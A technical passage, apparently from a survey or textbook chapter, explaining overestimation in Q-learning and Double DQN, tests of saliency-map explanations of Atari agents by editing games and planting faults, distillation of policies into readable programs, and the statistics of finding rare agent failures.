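If every estimate is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. A network whose errors are +1 or −1 at random also has a Bellman error of about 1 in size, although its estimates are a hundred times more accurate.

Missing data make this problem worse. Suppose that no action ever earns a reward, and that the data include the step from one state to a second but nothing after it. Estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the equation on these data, but both true values are 0.

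Fujimoto and colleagues also found the problem in practice when they trained networks to predict the returns of fixed policies for simulated robots and checked the predictions against rollouts. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, a method that directly minimises the Bellman error reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63 per cent of the average true value. Another method, which like DQN trains towards targets from an older copy of the network, had a mean squared Bellman error of 484, but its values were off by only 10 per cent.

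### Why Q-learning overestimates

Q-learning, the learning rule behind the DQN, treats the highest estimate in the next state as that state's value. Call the truly best action a\*. Whatever the errors are, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for a\*. If each estimate $\hat{Q}$ is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s,a^*)\right] = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

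and the left side is strictly greater if a worse or equal action sometimes gets a higher estimate than a\*. For example, suppose two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four, so it averages 10.5. In a paper of 2010, van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, relates this bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be someone who has overrated the prize.

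Having more actions usually increases the bias. Suppose m actions are equally good and the errors in their value estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The probability that all the errors are below x is $((1+x)/2)^m$, so the largest error averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

Theorem 1 of van Hasselt and colleagues does not need the errors to be random or independent. It concerns a state in which all m actions, two or more, have the same true optimal value V. If the errors add up to zero without all being zero, and C is the mean of their squares, then

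$$\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

For example, four actions might all truly be worth 10 but have estimates of 12, 10, 9 and 9. The errors are 2, 0, −1 and −1, which add up to zero. Their squares average 1.5, so C = 1.5 and the lower bound on the highest estimate is 10 + √0.5, or about 10.71. The highest estimate is 12, well above the bound.

The same numbers show why the theorem holds. Suppose all four errors were below 0.71. At most three could be positive, so the positive errors would total less than 2.12, and the negative errors would have to cancel that total. The squares of the negative errors would then add up to less than 4.5 and those of the positive errors to less than 1.5, for a total of less than 6. But the squares add up to 6, so at least one error must reach 0.71. Estimates of 10.71 for three actions and 7.88 for the fourth meet the bound exactly.

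The theorem depends on the actions being equally valuable. If two actions are worth 10 and 5 and their estimates are 9 and 6, the errors still cancel, but the highest estimate is 9 when the true maximum is 10. When the actions' values differ, the upward bias holds only on average.

Training then spreads the excess to the estimates for earlier states, multiplying it by γ at each step. If taking the maximum added 0.5 each time and γ were 0.99, the estimates would rise until they were 0.99 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 49.5 too high.

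Van Hasselt demonstrated the effect on roulette, where the right answer is easy to work out. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, and almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. A different schedule for the update size lowered this to about $9.60, which still made betting look better than walking away.

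Overestimation doesn't always make an agent play worse, because adding 50 to every value leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. It can do harm when it inflates some values more than others. In the two-state game, stopping is worth 1 and going on is worth 1.8. An agent that overestimated stopping by 1 and going on by 0.1 would value them at 2 and 1.9, so it would stop.

### Separating the choice from the valuation

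Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. If the estimates in the first set are 12, 10, 9 and 9, it picks the first action, but the second set is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. The resulting value is right on average when all the actions are equally good, but tends to be too low when they differ. For example, if two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the first set picks the worse one a quarter of the time, the average value is 9.5 instead of 10.

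Double DQN adapts this idea without adding a network. A DQN already has two sets of weights, the current ones, θ, and the older copy, θ⁻. The two targets are

$$Y^{\text{DQN}} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a;\ \theta^-)$$

$$Y^{\text{Double DQN}} = R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q\bigl(S_{t+1},\ \operatorname*{argmax}_a Q(S_{t+1}, a;\ \theta);\ \theta^-\bigr)$$

where argmax means the action with the highest estimate, as opposed to the estimate itself. In a DQN, the older copy both picks the action and values it. In a Double DQN, the current weights pick and the older copy values. Suppose the older copy's estimates are 12, 10, 9 and 9 and the current ones are 10, 11, 9 and 10. The DQN target uses 12. The Double DQN target uses 10, the older copy's figure for the second action.

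The separation is only partial because θ⁻ is a past version of θ and tends to share its errors. Immediately after each refresh, θ⁻ and θ are identical, so the DQN and Double DQN targets are identical too. Van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the time between refreshes in a tuned version of Double DQN to reduce overestimation further.

### The Atari experiment of 2015

To see how much this mattered in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained both kinds of agent for 200 million frames per game, which took about a week on one graphics processor (GPU). For six of the games they plotted the value estimates from six training runs, each with a different random seed. At regular intervals during training, they let the agent play for T = 125,000 steps and averaged its highest estimate at each step:

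$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a Q(S_t, a;\ \theta)$$

The paper prints "argmax" where this formula has "max". That must be a typo, because "argmax" would average the actions' labels instead of their values.

For the true values, they ran the best policy from training for several episodes and averaged the discounted returns from all the states it visited. If the value estimates were unbiased, they would match this average at the end of training. But the best policy was not necessarily the final one, so the two numbers may come from slightly different agents. The best policy probably earns more than the final one, which would make the measured gap too small. Nagarajan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each prediction with the return that the same agent earned from the same state.

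The DQN's estimates ended well above the true values, and Double DQN's ended much closer to them. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the DQN's estimates rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the overestimation began. Double DQN learned much more steadily in both games. Because the two algorithms differed only in the target, van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation had caused the instability. The comparison is better evidence than the timing alone, but changing the target could also have helped in some way other than lowering the estimates.

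Double DQN raised the median normalized score from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of the human tester's. In the paper's appendix, it scored higher than DQN in 30 of the 49 games and lower in 18, and both agents scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. The score rose from 6,012 to 15,150 in Asterix but fell from 8,309 to 4,139 in Centipede.

Van Hasselt and colleagues cite Pong as a game in which the DQN played optimally although it slightly overestimated its returns. "Almost optimally" would be safer, because in their table the DQN averages 18.9 points, while Double DQN averages 21, the maximum score.

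### Overestimation after Double DQN

Double DQN reduces the bias, but some estimation error remains, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Nagarajan and colleagues (revised November 2026) measured the remaining error in 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN still overestimated in all of them except Montezuma's Revenge.

Their own method, Deep Double Q-learning, is closer to the original idea. It trains two sets of action values, which share every layer of the network except the last. The target for the first set uses the next action rated highest by an older copy of that set, but takes that action's value from an older copy of the second set. The second set is trained the same way with the roles reversed. Both sets train on the same store of past steps, but each update uses a different sample for each set.

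The new method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47. It also makes half as many updates per step of play, which might have explained either result. But when the researchers trained Double DQN with the lower number of updates, its scores hardly changed. They also trained the new method with the higher number in 11 games, and it still generally overestimated less than Double DQN. Separating the two sets therefore seems to account for at least part of the improvement.

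Another version separates the two sets completely, giving each its own network. It overestimated least of all and in most games underestimated. If lower estimates always led to better play, it should have won everywhere. These are the average scores at the end of training:

| Game | Double DQN | Deep Double Q-learning | Two separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 13,372 | 22,896 | 27,554 |
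| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 99,211 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,596 |
| Tennis | 11.1 | 22.6 | −3.5 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 0 |

The separate networks did best by far in Demon Attack and learned nothing useful in Venture. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own store of past steps, the agent played badly in almost all of the 11 games they tried. They say their results do not establish that reducing overestimation improves play. This conclusion is more cautious than the one from 2015, and the table supports it.

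The experiments took an estimated 8 to 13 GPU-years. Each method needed 285 training runs, five in each of 57 games, and each run took several days. Repeated measurement also added to the computation. Each run included 200 evaluations of 125,000 steps, a total of 25 million steps of play, which is half as many as the training itself. Checking one finished agent with rollouts takes little compute, but comparing learning methods this way requires many agents.

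### What the returns leave open

Value estimates can be accurate even when the agent plays badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, Double DQN scored 0, while the human tester in van Hasselt and colleagues' tables scored 4,367. If an agent never earns a reward, its true return is zero from every state it visits. A network that predicts zero everywhere would then pass the check perfectly, because its predictions would match Qπ. Those predictions would still be badly wrong as estimates of Q\*, since much better play is clearly possible.

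Rollouts give a lower bound on Q\*, because no policy can earn more on average than an optimal one. If another agent earns more on average from the same state, the first agent's policy is not optimal. In several of the 2015 games, Double DQN's true values were higher than the DQN's, which is some evidence that the DQN's policy was not optimal in those games, although the two agents' averages covered different states. But a lower bound cannot show that an agent is playing perfectly, because a strategy that neither agent has tried might earn more.

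Both studies also measured mainly the actions that the agents preferred. Judging whether a choice was right requires the values of the rejected actions too, and the agents hardly ever took those. Forcing an agent to take one would still give its value only under the agent's own later play. The measured error can also differ from the network's average error over all actions. Suppose four actions are each worth 10 and the network estimates them at 12, 10, 9 and 9. The agent takes the first, and the check correctly records an overestimation of 2 for that action, but the average error over all four is zero.

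The measured average also covers only the states the agent reaches in its own games. If a Breakout agent always digs its tunnel on the left, its games provide no returns for positions with a tunnel on the right, so its value estimates for those positions could be far off without affecting the result.

Even a perfect match between predictions and returns would not explain the agent's choices. In Breakout, the score rises as bricks disappear, so a network that relies on the score shown on the screen and one that relies on the remaining bricks could predict returns equally well.

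## Testing visual explanations of Atari agents by editing the game and planting faults

One can test whether a Breakout agent relies on the displayed score or on the remaining bricks by changing the score, leaving the bricks alone, and seeing whether the agent plays differently. Researchers seldom did this. More often they drew a saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen that the network's output is most sensitive to, and inferred from it what the agent was doing. Atrey and colleagues tested three such inferences by editing the games. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent but cannot explain it on their own.

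### How saliency maps work

A Jacobian map gives the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the output would change as that pixel became brighter. These maps take little compute, because one backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives for an output. They are often hard to read, because the change that raises an output fastest is usually spread over scattered pixels that don't correspond to anything meaningful in the game.

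Perturbation maps hide part of the screen instead. In the method that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) set out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the program blurs one small patch of the frame at a time. Let I be the frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

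where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of the point is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I')\rVert^2$$

where u is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. In other words, S is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores.

Suppose the action scores for left, stay and right are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The agent no longer prefers any action, and S = ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Now suppose blurring the game's displayed score raises the action scores to 3, 2 and 1. The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the action scores, so the agent acts as before. But S = ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, so the map marks the displayed score as more important than the ball.

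To make an object map, a program finds whole objects by matching the screen against stored pictures, paints over each object in the background colour, and records how much the value of the action changes. Someone has to supply the pictures, so the map can only mark objects that a person thought to include.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues looked through 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Every claim treated a bright region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

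Two of the three claims are from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorised their routes. They added a pellet next to a path their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. When they turned the formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. The researchers ran the agent several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

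A more typical claim concerns Pong. Greydanus and colleagues saw that the map for a strong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats the game's predictable opponent. This could well be true, but they did not test it by making the opponent less predictable.

It is harder to see how to test the Seaquest study's claim that a diver was "misunderstood as an enemy". Suppose the network recognises the diver but shoots anyway, because shooting brings reward sooner than rescuing. The map would still mark the diver and the agent would still fire, so neither observation counts against a misunderstanding. Atrey and colleagues call the claim unfalsifiable because it is unclear what observation would count against it. One could instead claim that the agent's action probabilities stay the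 same when an enemy takes the diver's place, which an experiment could disprove.

They recommend stating every claim in a fixed form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\ \text{are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\},\ \text{resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For Breakout, this becomes the claim that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The behaviour is the hardest part to state exactly, because it is a pattern over many moves. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that explainable reinforcement learning still had no formal definition of behaviour in this sense, and they propose one.

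### Editing the game instead of the picture

Perturbation maps share the weakness of other tests that alter the input, because the game could never show a frame with a blurred ball. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the state of the game and let it draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that Clary and Jensen had helped to build. A researcher can pause a Toybox game at any point, export and change its state, and resume from there (*Toybox*, 2019).

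An edit can change more than intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, and they looked for edits that keep the concept being tested intact, such as shifting a tunnel sideways.

They trained their agents with A2C (advantage actor-critic). An A2C network outputs a probability for each action, rather than a value for each action as a DQN does, and the agent samples its move from these probabilities. The network also estimates the expected return from the current state under the agent's policy. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher return than this estimate. Unlike a DQN, A2C learns only from the agent's current play, not from stored past steps.

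In Breakout, the map lit up around a tunnel, which had led people to say that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. They reasoned that if the claim were true, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. Instead, the patch faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

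So the map was not marking tunnels as such. But the test measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. Saliency can also change even if the agent recognises the tunnel, because a tunnel that the ball can't reach soon may not affect the next move. Counting how often the ball goes into the moved tunnel would test aiming more directly.

The second experiment used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Since the game runs the same way each time, the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed only the displayed number, in four ways, and ran each version 50 times. The agent earned less in all four, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course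 as before. They then compared how far reward and object saliency departed from the original game at each of the first 1,000 steps:

| Displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Frozen | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

The paper's main text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but the table in its appendix shows only one as insignificant. All of them are weak, since even the largest accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation. The p-values are also probably too low, because successive steps of a game resemble each other.

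Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied very different results. They are right, but the experiment also supports part of what the map had suggested. Changing only the digits made the agent die sooner, so it did depend on them, which hardly anyone would have guessed from watching it play. It is still unclear whether the agent used the digits to keep its place or unexpected numbers simply disturbed the network.

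The third experiment concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed to become more salient when they came close. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and saliency were barely correlated for four of the five enemies, with coefficients between −0.04 and 0.12. (The paper prints −0.298 for one of them, but its p-value of 0.35 fits only −0.0298.) The fifth enemy's correlation was −0.275, so it tended to be more salient when it was closer. The researchers then moved the enemies nearer and farther. All five correlations were then between −0.063 and 0.039, and the one that had been −0.275 was −0.028. This change is the best argument in the paper for editing games, because recorded play alone would have supported the hypothesis for that enemy.

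For this agent, enemies did not become more salient as they got closer. The agent may still have avoided them, either by reacting to them in a way the maps missed or by following a memorised route that happened to be safe. The researchers did not check whether it turned away when they put an enemy in its path.

### Better maps and a benchmark

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues still formed and checked their hypotheses by inspecting maps by hand. Huber and colleagues wanted a test that a computer could run on thousands of frames. They compared five methods on DQNs trained on four games.

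Huber and colleagues first replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A saliency map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed surprisingly little when the output layer was randomized. The maps depended much more on that layer when Huber and colleagues measured the effect on the chosen action alone, instead of on all actions together.

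In their main test, they covered the whole screen and then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. They ran four versions, covering the screen with either black or random noise and measuring either the action's value or its advantage, which is how much better it is than the other actions. Value and advantage can disagree, since a region may raise every action's value without affecting the choice.

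No method did well on all four versions. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method when pixels were covered with noise and the measure was advantage. Two of the methods beat the random maps after being adjusted for noise, but they then did no better than random maps when the cover was black. The results therefore depend partly on whether the method and the test hide pixels in the same way. The test also gives the network mostly blank screens, the same weakness that led Atrey and colleagues to edit games.

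SARFA, which Puri and colleagues designed in 2020, was the best method for advantage. It rates a region as important if hiding it makes the chosen action less likely without much changing the agent's preferences among the other actions. The SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined never marked the displayed game score as important, while all the other methods regularly did. The game score is useful for judging how well the game is going but usually of little use for choosing the next move, so both results could be correct.

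*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the blurring method to a layer inside the network instead of to its final outputs. Saulières also describes a comparison of agents' saliency maps with records of where people look while playing, in which the maps grew more like human gaze as training went on. This similarity doesn't validate the maps, because an agent doesn't have to use the same parts of the screen as a person.

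### Faults that the experimenter knows

An experimenter who builds part of a system knows how that part works and can check explanations against it. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari 2600 console in software so that derivatives can pass through it. On all 64 games tested, the rebuilt versions match the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position is a whole number and its derivative is zero, so an ordinary gradient map would imply that the joystick has no effect on the screen. With a smooth approximation for the position, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. So far this tests explanations of the console, whose workings are fully known, and not of an agent that plays on it.

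Greydanus and colleagues had already tried something similar with agents. They trained networks to imitate an expert and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. Control agents saw random values there. Both kinds played at or above human level and looked alike, but their saliency maps differed clearly. Of 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, 35.5 per cent judged the control agent more robust from ordinary video, and 58.1 per cent did so after also seeing the maps.

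*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding study. The researchers trained a Space Invaders agent with its own ship masked, so it never saw where it was. The agent took 160 million game steps to play well, but eventually scored almost the same as a normal agent. The researchers had first tried other faults and rejected them because anyone could have spotted them by watching the agent play. For example, an agent that saw half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding.

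Their explanations are altered frames that show what would have to be different for the agent to choose another action. The program makes small changes to the agent's internal representation of a frame until the agent prefers another action. A second network, trained on the agent's games, then draws a frame to match. The generated frames are imperfect. One Seaquest frame contained two submarines. When 30 people rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), the generated frames averaged 4.0 and real frames averaged 5.0.

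In the main study, 60 people with no expertise in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one was faulty. They then worked through 20 explanations and answered again. Half of them saw the generated frames, while the other half saw real frames chosen from a store of 25 million to show the most similar situation in which the agent had acted differently.

| Explanation | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked it after | Named the exact fault after |
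|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 60% |
| Similar real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the fault before seeing the explanations. The generated frames helped people identify it because the ship never moved in them. The faulty agent could not see the ship, so the ship's position made no difference to it. In the real frames, the ship's position often changed along with much of the rest of the scene, which hid the fault. Comparison with the second group also makes it unlikely that the first improved merely through practice.

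The result is strong for this fault, but the study's design somewhat favored the method. The participants knew that one agent was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four objects. The researchers also adjusted the generator for the faulty agent to make the changes in its frames easier to see. Failing to see one object is also the kind of fault that a picture can reveal. Even so, the finding about the ship has held up with another method. In the examples published in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a different generator also left the faulty agent's ship where it was and sometimes moved the normal agent's.

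### Agents with known goals

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave agents known goals instead of planting faults. They trained four DQNs on Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation, and random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

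| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. The reward forecast did well only for the goal of losing a life, where 50.5 per cent of answers were correct. Only that goal has negative rewards, so a minus sign revealed it. The saliency map did no better than chance, and people could not tell that it was not helping them. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about it, and got 24 per cent of those right.

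The comparison puts SARFA at a disadvantage, because its designers meant it to explain the agent's next action, not a long-term goal. People did best when they watched a recording of the agent playing, which requires no account of the network.

There is also some doubt about the answer key. Towers and colleagues know which reward they used in training, but an agent may have learned something slightly different from what that reward called for. They admit that the agents sometimes made moves that did not serve their supposed goals. Some of the "wrong" answers could therefore have been reasonable descriptions of what the agent was doing. (Researchers who plant hidden objectives in language models face the same difficulty.)

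### Scoring explanations by repairs

Picking a fault from a list of four is still far from what a developer needs, which is to get the agent working again. In August 2026, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, proposed a benchmark called EvalXRL that would measure this directly. An AI coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement-learning agent, its source code, and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It may run experiments and retrain the agent before submitting a repair. If P stands for performance on the task, the repair scores

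$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1. Suppose the agent earned 100 before the researchers broke it and 40 afterwards. A repair that brings it back to 85 scores 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 70 without any explanation method, that scores 0.5, and the method gets credit only for the difference of 0.25. The calculation never uses the optimal policy, because the undamaged agent serves as the reference.

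One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a small grid with treasures worth 10 and 1. If the large treasure takes two steps longer to reach, a discount factor of 0.3 reduces its value to 0.9, compared with 1 for the small treasure, so the agent takes the small one. At 0.99, the large treasure would be worth 9.8. Other faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a cooling system trained on summer weather but used in winter.

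The plan includes two controls, a coding agent that gets no explanation method and another that gets a plain description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect that even the second will sometimes fail to make a perfect repair, because a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct fix. They also predict that at least one method will worsen the repair of at least one fault by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. Olson and colleagues' similar frames made people worse at picking out the faulty agent, which suggests this is plausible.

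EvalXRL was only a design when it came out, and no pilot results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The main problem could be that the coding agent finds faults too easily in the control without explanations. A good coding agent may notice a discount factor of 0.3 by reading the training code, which would leave nothing for an explanation to add. It may also recognize common bugs from its own training. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this, and plan to test whether it can name a bug from a description alone and to add unfamiliar combinations of faults. They also say that a method could raise the score without improving anyone's understanding. For example, a false explanation might still lead someone to the right line of code.

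### Policies short enough to read

All these tests try to establish whether a separate explanation matches a network that nobody can read. If the policy itself were short enough to read, there would be nothing to match. The policy would be its own explanation, complete and exact, and anyone could work out what it would do in a situation that had never come up. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print such a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With x for the car's position and v for its velocity, the program computes

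$$\begin{aligned}\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\ \text{coast:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630\\ \text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054\end{aligned}$$

and takes the action with the highest result. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car at rest gets 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. If it is rolling left at v = −0.01, the results are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and it pushes left. So at this point the program pushes the car the way it is already rolling, which is how one builds up speed on a swing. No saliency map could give such a definite answer, and a reader can check it with a pencil.

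Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies (weighted sums like the one above, decision trees, and very small networks) to find out how much reward is lost in exchange for readability. They let the simple policy play, recorded what the original network would have done in each state that came up, and fitted the simple policy to those actions. This worked better than fitting it to the network's own games, probably because a policy trained only on those games never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

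On classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, the simple policies almost always matched the networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, but results varied widely between games. In Pong, a decision tree did best, and simpler policies did better than more complicated ones up to a point. In Seaquest, none of the policies reached the 2,000 points that Kohler and colleagues counted as solving the game, although the DQN that neglected its divers had scored about 5,000. The loss from using a simple policy therefore ranges from nothing to most of the score, and no single type of policy was best everywhere.

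A readable Seaquest policy may still be possible. The trees had at most 128 nodes, each experiment was limited to four hours, and the experiments covered only about 400 policies on the four Atari games, all trained by imitation. But the Atari policies had an advantage over a DQN because they received lists of objects and their positions instead of pixels. The readable program therefore leaves out the step of recognising a diver.

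Kohler and colleagues also assessed readability through measurements, without human participants. They wrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python and measured how long it took to choose an action and how many bytes it filled. Trees were faster than small networks because choosing an action involves only one path through the tree, but a compact network could take up less space. A tree with 128 nodes may be quick to follow for one move but too large for anyone to keep in mind.

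A distilled program also explains only its own behavior, which may differ from that of the network it came from. If the program scores lower than the network, the two must act differently in some states, and in those states the program describes the network incorrectly. This doesn't matter if the program can replace the network, but anyone who needs the network's higher score still has to explain the network.

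## Finding rare failures: what simulation costs

If a network can't be interpreted or replaced, people have to run it to find out how it behaves. They can recognise a failure without knowing the optimal policy, since a robot that has fallen over has failed whatever the values of Q\*. But each run takes computing time or money, and a good agent may fall only once in 100,000 attempts.

### How many runs are enough

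Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of n runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n clean runs, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed to operate without deaths or complications. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can rule out only complication rates above 1 per cent. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound becomes 4.7/n and the total needed rises to about 470,000.

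Measuring the rate takes far more runs than bounding it. The standard error of the observed rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about $1/\sqrt{np}$ as a fraction of p. To reduce this relative error to 10 per cent, np must be 100, so the evaluation needs about 100 failures. At one failure in 100,000 runs, that takes 10 million runs.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. They say it would need to test its car for at least 100 million miles. By the rule above it needs 300 million, because a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing that distance without a crash. Their appendix overstates the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p runs, giving it as over 50 per cent when their own formula gives 13.5 per cent. In August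 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving, so such distances are no longer unrealistic. But miles driven with old software are only indirect evidence about the current version.

Ordinary crashes are easier to count. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. Showing that a self-driving car does better would take 2.4 million km without a crash.

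### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drives a racing car around a new track in each run and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body that starts in one of about 60 million standing poses and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. They took the poses from successful runs of another agent, so they knew it was possible to stay standing from each one.

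The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need about 330,000 runs, more than the agent needed for training, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall. Someone who used only as many runs for testing as for training could easily conclude that the agent never fell.

Earlier in training, the same agents had failed much more often. Uesato and colleagues used records from that period to train a second network to predict failures. Given a starting condition x and a description θ of the agent's version, such as how far its training had progressed, the network outputs f(x, θ), an estimate of the probability that this version fails from x. They then set θ to describe the final agent, for which they had recorded hardly any failures.

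The predictor can identify the most dangerous starts even if it gets the overall failure rate wrong. Suppose the true probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g is the difficulty of the start and h is the weakness of the agent. Early versions of the agent provide many examples for learning g. An error in h for the final agent multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of starts doesn't change.

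To find a failure, the program draws 10,000 random poses, or 1,000 random tracks, and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails. These are the median results for five agents of each kind:

| Expected runs to find one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starts chosen with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
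| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This usually found a failure sooner than random testing did. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle all the conditions that had once made it fail, and it still fell from other poses.

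### From one failure to a failure rate

One failure proves that an agent can fail, which is also why people search for blunders by superhuman chess and Go programs, but it does not show how often the agent fails in normal use. One fall in 33 runs is the rate for unusually difficult poses, and using it as the general rate would overstate how often the agent falls by a factor of thousands.

Importance weighting corrects for this. Let P(x) be the probability of start x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test. If $C_t$ is 1 when run t fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

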